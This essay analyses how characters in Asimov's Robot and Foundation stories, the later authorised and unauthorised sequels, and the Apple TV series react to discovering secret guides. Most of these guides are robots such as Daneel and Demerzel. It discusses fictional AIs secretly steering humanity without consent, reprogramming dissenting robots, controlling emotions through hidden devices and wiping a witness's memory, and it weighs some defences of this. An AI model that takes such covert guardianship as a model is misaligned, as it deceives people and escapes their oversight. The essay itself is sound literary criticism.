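People can know a robot's rules in advance. When Pelorat says on the Moon that robots must yield to human will, he treats the rules as a kind of guarantee, and Calvin trusts the Machines because she trusts the First Law. In the closing lines of *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), she looks back on a career that began when robots could not speak and ends with them standing between mankind and destruction. Of the four people in the table who know that a robot or a machine is guiding them, three accept it.

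Byerley is the exception, but a difficult one, because he may be a robot. In "Evidence" (1946), a political opponent accuses him of being one, and Asimov never settles the matter. Harlan is a difficult case for a different reason, because he accepts Noÿs and her people although they are human.

Most people in the saga would hardly be reassured to learn that their guide was a robot. Joranum called Demerzel a robot because he expected the charge to ruin him, and nobody replied, as Calvin would have, that a robot might make an excellent First Minister. If Daneel had faced the people of Trantor instead of Trevize, they might well have hated him most for being a robot.

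The Laws may matter mainly because they give people a reason to trust the guide's motives. If so, the fact that the guide is a robot isn't really a separate explanation. It is one way to persuade people that the guide wants to serve, and Noÿs persuades Harlan without being a robot.

### Thirty-six years between the stories

Reger divides Asimov's career into two periods, with the hunt in the first and the meeting on the Moon in the second. Asimov was about thirty when the story of the hunt finished its run and sixty-six when *Foundation and Earth* came out. Perhaps he grew fonder of hidden guides, or more tired of the people who oppose them.

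The dates don't support this, because each period contains both reactions. Calvin welcomes the Machines in a 1950 story, when the hunt had just ended, and Byerley objects to them on the same page. Harlan abolishes one group of guardians in a 1955 novel. Branno and Gendibal, who are both hostile, first appear in 1982.

Asimov did not take the hunters' side in 1950, either. He gives the last chapter of *Second Foundation* to the First Speaker, who looks out at a galaxy "now safe forever" because the hunters have failed. The mood of the time should have favoured the guides as well. In his article on urgency in Asimov and Heinlein, Käkelä discusses the critic Albert Berger's view that science fiction writers in *Astounding* responded to depression, war and fascism with authoritarian schemes for holding off chaos, because they didn't trust the masses to govern themselves. If the decade explained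 the difference, we would expect grateful subjects in the earlier books and rebels in the later ones.

Darell and Trevize have much the same grievance, that they are not their own masters. Asimov made the same complaint about himself between the two books, when the first $25,000 for a new Foundation novel arrived in 1981. His editor agreed with him, and Asimov went on to write the novel.

### Something left to decide

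The clearest difference in the table is whether the guide leaves the discoverer anything to decide. Daneel waits for Trevize's verdict. Noÿs explains herself to Harlan while he holds a gun on her, and he can still shoot. Seldon's case fits less well because Daneel offers him work and a partnership, though Seldon could abandon the work and betray the partnership. All three discoverers accept the guidance, while only Calvin does among the six who get no such offer.

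The Machines treat Calvin and Byerley exactly alike, but their different jobs may explain why they disagree. Byerley has just learned that the highest office on Earth, which he holds, decides nothing of importance. Calvin has spent her life defending robots against people who feared them, and she now learns how completely the robots have justified her.

Branno learns that somebody else is steering her ship, and Gendibal learns that the Second Foundation is not at the top. Darell had liked to think that his Foundation was "captain of its collective soul". But Seldon and Trevize discover that the most powerful being in the galaxy needs them.

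The explanation that best fits these stories is that people accept a hidden guide if they think the guide means well and if the discovery leaves them with an important part in what the guide is doing. The second condition somewhat weakens the case for the guides, because a guide can give an important part to one person, such as Trevize, but not to a quintillion people. A guide who reveals himself only to those he needs could win sincere consent from each of them without ever finding out whether everyone else would agree.

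Nine reactions are very little evidence. If three of the nine were picked at random, the chance that all three would come from the four who accept is 4/84, or about 5%. But many explanations are competing, and if seven independent factors each had a 5% chance of fitting this well by luck, at least one would do so about 30% of the time. The idea about the discoverer's importance has even weaker support, because it was drawn from these same cases, so its good fit to them proves little.

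The cases aren't independent, either. They come from six works by Asimov, who decided both what each guide would offer and how each discoverer would respond. Often those choices had to fit an existing plot. Trevize could hardly have rejected Galaxia on the Moon without undoing the ending of *Foundation's Edge*. The comparison can suggest what Asimov found believable, but it isn't evidence of how real people would react to learning that someone was secretly steering them.

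### Hidden again, and deeper

Käkelä (2017), in *The Cowboy Politics of an Enlightened Future*, uses the term "guardianship" for a pattern that recurs in Asimov's Robot and Foundation stories, in which enlightened heroes or other entities take power over the masses and constantly manage humanity's course. He thinks this pattern connects Asimov's work of the 1940s and 1950s with the novels of the 1980s. Guardianship repeatedly causes tension and resentment because it limits people's freedom, but the stories seldom respond with a call for democracy. They tend to conclude that the guardians must stay secret and outside the society they manage, and then they often reveal another, better hidden group behind the first.

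Käkelä traces the guardian back to the lone gunman of the western. Science fiction in Asimov's youth turned this figure into an engineer or politician who defends the crowd with his quick mind and bypasses its democratic procedures. The gunman rides off when the village is safe. If he stays to run it, he begins to look like a tyrant. Secrecy lets Asimov's guardian appear to leave while he continues to guide events. Daneel, under the name Demerzel, resigns as First Minister but goes on guiding the galaxy for centuries.

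The manipulators also always have a reason to hurry. In his earlier article, Käkelä argues that a permanent sense of emergency justifies the manipulation and puts off any serious thought about slower, more democratic methods. The Seldon Plan responds to the threat of 30,000 years of darkness, Gaia says it must act within a generation, and Trevize, on the Moon, raises the threat of an invasion from another galaxy. Byerley's world has no emergency, since the Machines have already dealt with famine and unemployment. His objection may sound so strong partly because nobody can tell him that there is no time to discuss it.

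The saga's exposures fit the claim about secrecy well. After each one, the public either believes something false or knows nothing, and the four people who meet Daneel on the Moon are unlikely to tell anyone.

Darell's hostility and Trevize's acceptance therefore both leave the guides safer than before. The guides had also helped to arrange both exposures, and they knew what response they needed. The Second Foundation needed enemies who would believe they had won, while Daneel needed a judge who would confirm Galaxia. Both got the response they needed, so the difference between the two may be due as much to what the guides needed as to anything in Darell or Trevize.

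This explanation covers the plots and largely leaves out the characters' feelings. The guardians used Darell's resentment, but they would have much preferred that he never felt it.

Käkelä also warns that the people whom the guardians steer, the most important component of Asimov's grand experiment, are in danger of being overlooked. The table of discoverers has the same fault, since it contains a mayor, a World Co-ordinator, some scientists and a man with a gift for reaching correct conclusions. The ordinary people who give an opinion of a hidden guide, such as Leemor the sailor and Poli the maid, appear for only a page or two, and nobody gives them a decision to make.

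*The End of Eternity* (1955) lies outside the two series that Käkelä studies, and it only partly follows his pattern. A second, better hidden group does stand behind the guardians of time, but it wants guardianship to stop, and the novel ends with humanity free to make its own mistakes. Asimov gave Noÿs a good argument for that ending, but he did not end the Foundation books that way. The nearest thing in them is the Second Foundation's staged defeat.

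"The Evitable Conflict" is also a partial exception, at least in the version that closes *I, Robot*. Asimov framed that book as a series of interviews, so Calvin tells the whole story of the Machines to a reporter, who is free to print it. At the end she tells him, "You will see what comes next." The reporter adds that she has since died, but doesn't say how the public reacted to her account.

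## How later writers and the television series retell the exposure

Asimov died in 1992 without writing what happens after Trevize's decision on the Moon. Other authors have retold how the hidden guides are discovered, and most change who discovers them. In their versions, Daneel's critics include other robots, his own agent Dors Venabili and an old, disappointed Hari Seldon. These retellings provide new cases for testing the explanations for hostility and deference, though they can't settle what Asimov meant.

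### Asimov's argument with himself

In 1995, Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin signed a contract with HarperCollins and Asimov's estate for three new Foundation novels. *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997) records their discussion of the plans at a conference in April 1996, before any of the books had appeared. Brin described the saga as a series of solutions that each created a new problem. The Second Foundation kept the Plan on course but left humanity with a permanent aristocracy. Robots removed that danger, because they have no children and can't found a ruling class. Brin called them "trustworthy eunuchs" and thought Asimov's Empire more Chinese than Roman. But the servants now had the memory and free will that their masters lacked, and Gaia was supposed to put human beings back in charge.

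In *Foundation's Triumph*, a review of the third novel, Olson likewise writes that Asimov invented Gaia because he had come to see the evil in a secret dictatorship of the mental elite. That is possible, but Asimov can't have created Gaia to solve the problem of an all-powerful Daneel, as Brin's sequence has it, because Gaia appeared in 1982 and Daneel became the hidden guide only in 1986.

Brin has returned to the subject on his blog. Brin (2023), in *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox*, describes Daneel's robots as loyal "but relentlessly manipulative". In a December 2014 post, he objects that Galaxia would squash humanity into a single mind with a single thought. He says Asimov had begun to look for a way out and had left hints about it, but these are clues to a novel Asimov never wrote. Reger, who relies on the published novels, says Asimov's characters accept the shared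 mind as the natural and desired end of history. Trevize chooses Galaxia grudgingly, which fits neither reading very well.

Benford has a simpler explanation for the layers of guides. He thinks both of Asimov's series are about control, since the Three Laws control robots and psychohistory controls history. He told the conference that a conspiracy can solve a problem of control, but that you then probably need a second conspiracy. His own novel, *Foundation's Fear* (1997), is mainly about how a mathematician could become First Minister. According to Publishers Weekly, it also features computer simulations of Voltaire and Joan of Arc that take on lives of their own. The novel bears on hidden guidance mostly through Benford's idea that an empire can learn things that none of its members knows. If so, a society might correct its own course without anyone guiding it, a possibility the Second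 Foundation never considers.

### Robots who reject the Zeroth Law

In *An Extended Vacation on Trantor*, Bear says he wrote the second book because he thought Asimov had not had time to deal with some larger questions of "predestination and freedom". In an essay on robots, he says that the Zeroth Law turns Daneel into "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", and that Asimov knew how dire the law's implications were.

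Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) takes place around the time of Seldon's trial and introduces the Calvinians, robots who obey the original Three Laws and reject Daneel's addition to them. At the 1996 conference, Brin had said he wanted such robots to argue that there is no Zeroth Law, and that human beings should be obeyed and should know the truth about their own past. They regard Daneel as a heretic whose new law lets him do whatever he can rationalise as good for humanity. Brin agreed with them about the danger, saying that the Three Laws are no use for controlling robots who are "smart enough to be lawyers".

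The sect takes its name from Susan Calvin, an odd choice because she welcomed the Machines' secret rule. Stephen Byerley would have been a better namesake for robots who wanted humans to govern themselves.

Daneel responds to the Calvinians mostly with force. In the opening chapters of Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), Daneel's side captures thirty of them and ships them toward a secret repair world for "conversion" to the Zeroth Law. Daneel deals with robots who disagree with him much as the Second Foundation deals with people, by altering their minds. A robot called Lodovik Trema hijacks the shipment before it arrives.

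Trema once served Daneel, but an accident freed him from the Laws of Robotics, and he now behaves well because he chooses to. Daneel can't decide what to do about him and has even trusted him with the prisoners. Dors thinks Daneel should have destroyed him, since Trema's private ethics might lead him to harm somebody at any moment. The same objection could apply to Daneel, whose reading of the Zeroth Law might also lead him to harm somebody.

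The Calvinian robots oppose Daneel, even though they know what he is, share his concern for human beings and have no reason to suspect him of ambition. If people accept Daneel because he is a robot, other robots should accept him most readily. Their opposition, like the example of Byerley, suggests that trust in a guide's motives is not enough. They object that no human being has the authority to tell Daneel to stop.

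### Seldon after he has served his purpose

In Asimov's own books, Seldon learns who Daneel is and remains loyal to him for life. Brin starts from the same friendship but gives Seldon doubts. *Foundation's Triumph* opens with Seldon frail and in a wheelchair, hearing the words "I am finished" over and over in his head. He has just recorded his last message for the vault on Terminus, and although his followers still revere him, nobody needs him any more. Daneel's three robot bodyguards have left him in the recording studio because Daneel had urgent work for them elsewhere.

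Seldon only now questions what he has built. He sees that the Second Foundation will become an aristocracy of mentalics, and the idea doesn't appeal to him, even if its members are kind. He also knows that Daneel has a different plan, which will use psychohistory for a while and then make it meaningless. He feels he has earned an explanation from Daneel by "doing his bidding all these years".

This fits the idea that people accept a hidden guide as long as they have an important part in the guide's work. Seldon defers to Daneel in Asimov's novels, where he has such a part, but begins to object in Brin's after losing it. He has also had more time to think by then, and a dying man may worry more about what he leaves behind. But he learned about Daneel decades earlier, so the discovery alone can't explain why he starts asking questions now.

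He goes on to learn more about the "chaos worlds", planets that burst into extraordinary creativity and then collapse in violence. Seldon suppressed them as First Minister, and his adopted son Raych died on one. Asimov Reviews' *Foundation's Triumph* explains that the three authors blame an infection that limits human inventiveness. Devices in orbit have also been controlling people's emotions on all twenty-five million inhabited worlds for tens of thousands of years. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that nobody noticed them. The devices make Daneel's guidance far more intrusive than the occasional nudges he describes to Trevize.

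Daneel argues that humanity is not yet ready, and that whole planets would go mad without these restraints. This is a reasonable defence of emergency treatment, but a weaker one of treatment that has lasted throughout the Empire's history, particularly when people don't know they are ill. If the robots had told them about the infection, scientists on millions of worlds could have looked for a cure, although the robots would answer that they feared just such a burst of research.

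Seldon partly accepts this. Rebels from a chaos world show him ancient ships full of records of the human past, knowledge that the Calvinians want people to have. Seldon then lets robots destroy the ships and their records.

### What troubles Dors

In *Foundation's Triumph*, Dors makes a more specific objection. Trema gives her the head of Giskard, Daneel's old partner, and from it she learns how the two robots arrived at the Zeroth Law. She still thinks Daneel was right and the Calvinians were wrong, but she is upset that he and Giskard went ahead "without consulting any humans at all" (quoted in Switzer 2018), and she turns against Daneel.

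Her case separates two questions that usually go together in Asimov: whether a guide's policy is right, and whether anyone entitled to decide has agreed to it. She shares Daneel's goal, trusts his motives, and has spent her life in his service. Several of the proposed explanations imply that she should defer to him, but she rebels because nobody gave human beings a say.

Brin doesn't accept that Daneel's later use of Trevize answers Dors, even though Daneel does finally consult somebody. In the discussion that Bear and colleagues published, Brin denied that Trevize has any gift for being right. He suggested that Daneel's robots raised Trevize to believe he had one, so that he would eventually order them to do what they had already decided on. A robot finds it easier to change the human condition if a human orders it to. By the same account, Seldon grew up obsessed with predictability because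 robots wanted him that way. Chapter 5 of *Foundation's Triumph* seems to hint at this when the elderly Seldon remembers a kind teacher who taught him that people can be predictable, and who for some reason merges in his memory with Dors.

Asimov's novels don't give Trevize such an upbringing. Trevize hates the choice he has made, which counts against ordinary tampering but not against Brin's suggestion, because robots who had trained him to trust his certainties would not have needed to make him like them. Brin's suggestion also explains why Trevize can be so sure, wrongly, that Bliss is a robot. The offer of a decision best distinguished the guides whom people accept, but if Brin is right, that offer would itself be a way to produce acceptance.

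### A human judge and a bet

Late in the novel, one group of robots kidnaps Seldon and takes him to Earth, intending to send him five hundred years into the future. Kirkus Reviews says he is to safeguard the Plan, but Asimov Reviews says he is to judge Daneel when Daneel reveals his real intentions. That would be about the time of Trevize's decision. Daneel had managed Seldon's career from the start, but he would not have chosen him as the judge. Seldon's granddaughter Wanda and Daneel stop the robots from sending him.

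Seldon and Daneel have a last talk as friends. According to Bewildering Stories, Seldon bets that his two Foundations will go on fostering individuality even after Galaxia has absorbed humanity. He wins if anyone is still publishing the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years, because a single mind that remembers everything would hardly need an encyclopedia.

The first chapter of Brin's novel opens with an extract from the 117th edition of the Encyclopedia Galactica, dated 1054 years after the founding of Terminus and some 550 years after Trevize first chose Galaxia. The extract suggests that Seldon wins the bet, although Galaxia was expected to take centuries and might only be delayed. It also states that Seldon spent his last months "uneventfully". Future historians evidently know nothing about the robots, the kidnapping or the bet, so this exposure, like all the others, leaves the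 public ignorant.

Asimov Reviews praises Brin's book for opening a way past Gaia. If people can overcome the infection, they may advance so far as individuals that they absorb Gaia instead of being absorbed by it. Bewildering Stories complains that Brin does little more than restate the problems. But the bet does add something, because Seldon neither fights Daneel nor gives in to him. He tells Daneel to his face that the plan is mistaken and remains fond of him, which hardly any character manages in Asimov's own books.

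### When everyone can predict

The mathematician Donald Kingsbury wrote *Psychohistorical Crisis* (2001) without the estate's permission, so he changed the names; Trantor, for example, became Splendid Wisdom. In the novel, set in the 761st century, the Second Foundation's scheme has worked, and psychohistorians rule a galactic empire. Unlike Asimov's Second Foundation, they govern openly, but the people they govern may not learn their science. Publishers Weekly found the book long-winded but its far future convincing.

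Stoddard's (2002) review of Kingsbury's novel *Psychohistorical Crisis*, written for a libertarian magazine, calls it a devastating critique of Asimov's vision. Kingsbury thinks that a monopoly on knowledge is unstable. Anyone else who learns to predict history threatens the rulers' forecasts, so the rulers must find and suppress such people. Even if they begin with the best intentions, they must become more and more ruthless to keep their monopoly. Dissidents in the novel include a psychohistorian known as the Admiral. The Second Foundation faced a milder form of this problem when Terminus took up brain science.

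Asimov's ignorance condition implies that prediction would fail if everyone could do it. Kingsbury instead imagines a society in which everyone plans and allows for the plans of others. A plan lasts only if everyone involved finds it compatible with their own aims. Stoddard compares this to an equilibrium in game theory, where nobody gains by changing course alone.

A forecast can come true even when people know about it. Suppose that 90% of a town's drivers would use a certain bridge if nobody published a forecast, and that for every 10 percentage points in a published forecast, 8% of the town's drivers decide to go another way. Publishing a forecast of 90% would make it badly wrong, because 72% would go another way and only 18% would use the bridge. But a forecast of 50% would come true, because the forecaster has already allowed for the 40% who would go another way. Some such forecast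 always exists as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in how people respond.

Prediction therefore remains possible after publication, at least in principle, but publication changes the outcome from 90% to 50%. Anyone who wanted 90% had a good reason to keep quiet. This supports the suspicion that the guardians keep their secret more to protect the result they want than to protect their ability to forecast.

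But a forecast that stays accurate once published may be hard to find. A reader whom Brin quotes on his blog describes "Seldon's Paradox", using Marx as an example. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer and revolt. Factory owners took him seriously and accepted reforms, which made the prediction false. Their successors stopped worrying and undid the reforms, so the prediction began to come true again. In the traffic example, this would mean that drivers overreact to each forecast and the traffic swings back and forth without settling.

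An equilibrium may also be a bad one. Kingsbury's example of an equilibrium comes from the Bronze Age, when merchants, officials and temples adopted the same units of measurement without being ordered to, because it suited each of them. Everyone gains from a common measure, but it is less clear that everyone would gain if a thousand hostile worlds could predict one another's wars. A stable balance among them might be a permanent arms race.

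Kingsbury strengthens Darell's side of the argument by giving people reason to resist even unselfish rulers. He also offers a way around another problem with hidden guidance. A guide can give an important part to one person, such as Trevize, but not to a quintillion people. If the guides share the science, everyone has something to decide, and a hidden guide has little left to do.

### The robot behind the emperors

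The Apple TV series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, puts the robot at the centre of the Empire. Three clones of the emperor Cleon I, each a different age, rule together as Brother Dawn, Brother Day and Brother Dusk. Their adviser Demerzel, played by Laura Birn, is a robot in the form of a woman. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* identifies her with the Daneel of the novels, but her history is quite different from his.

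Season 2 (2023) reveals that humans once won a war against the robots and that an emperor kept Demerzel as a prisoner. Thousands of years later, the young Cleon found her in a hidden room, cut into pieces but still able to talk. He freed her when he was old, after implanting a device that bound her to his dynasty. He meant her to be his real successor and his clones to be the Empire's public face. She raises them, manages them and kills those who stray from the course she has set.

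Brother Dusk finds that somebody has conditioned him never to wonder about Demerzel's origins, and he overcomes this only when a former lover, Rue Corintha, presses him. The two of them learn her whole story from a projection of Cleon I, and Demerzel kills them. Before he dies, Dusk marks Demerzel's neck with green paint, the sign of a traitor. Brother Dawn sees the mark and flees with Queen Sareth, who is pregnant with his child and suspects Demerzel of helping to murder her family. A digital copy of Hari Seldon also works out that Demerzel really governs. He ignores Brother Day, addresses Demerzel and gives her the Prime Radiant, which holds his equations.

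Dusk's case supports the idea that deference comes from tampering more directly than anything in Asimov's account of Trevize does. Someone built the deference into Dusk, and he loses it once he notices. Seldon's response fits the idea that deference comes from shared goals, since he wants a powerful ally who will look after humanity. But Demerzel had not raised him or murdered his family, so it was easier for him to stay calm.

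In season 3 (2025), set more than a century and a half later, Demerzel confesses to a priestess, Zephyr Vorellis. According to Looper, she reveals in the first episode that she is a robot and explains that the Zeroth Law allowed robots to fight human beings. In later talks she admits that she arranged the bombing of Trantor's Star Bridge to bring about the Foundation indirectly. She evidently wants somebody to know what she has done, but she wipes the priestess's memory after every session, so Vorellis can't keep any opinion she forms of it.

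Cleon's device forces Demerzel to protect a dynasty as well as serve humanity, even where protecting it does humanity no good. This makes her harder to trust than Daneel, who chose to serve humanity and has to defend that choice as his own, but it also makes her easier to pity. The Brother Day of season 3 pities her somewhat. He finds the head of another robot, which Demerzel could link herself to and so escape Cleon's control. She hesitates, but talks him through activating it. In the novels, nobody who discovers a hidden guide offers to free them, because nobody else controls Daneel or the Speakers.

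### The end of season 3

The finale departs sharply from the books. Eddy (2026), in *May the Light Never Dim*, recounts that Brother Dusk, who now calls himself Brother Darkness, murders Day and the clones waiting to succeed him. He also destroys Demerzel by putting the infant Dawn into a machine that vaporises whatever is in its beam. The device in her brain forces her to try to shield the child, and both die.

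Demerzel had told the three emperors that the Prime Radiant showed the Empire ending within four months, and Darkness believes that his coup fulfils this prediction. Her prediction helps to bring about what it foretold, whereas Marx's forecast, in the account Brin quotes, helped to prevent it. She would have been safer keeping the prediction secret, as the ignorance condition requires.

Darkness is the only character in any version of the Foundation story who discovers a hidden guide, in his case Demerzel, and destroys her. His success supports the modest claim that what people do with their resentment depends on their power, since he attacks when he can use her loyalty to his family against her. The series can no longer have this Demerzel meet Trevize unless somebody rebuilds her.

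It has kept the Moon, however. The head that Day activated sends a signal to other robots there, and Eddy points out that one of them looks like Day. Lee Pace, who plays Day, has confirmed he will be in season 4. Apple renewed the series shortly before the season 3 finale, but its former showrunner, David S. Goyer, is no longer involved. *Foundation Season 4* (Pak, 2025) quotes him as saying that the new team is "charting their own path" and that he believes they aren't using his plans. *Fundación temporada 4* (Hernández Luján, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that the new season will reach Apple TV in 2027.
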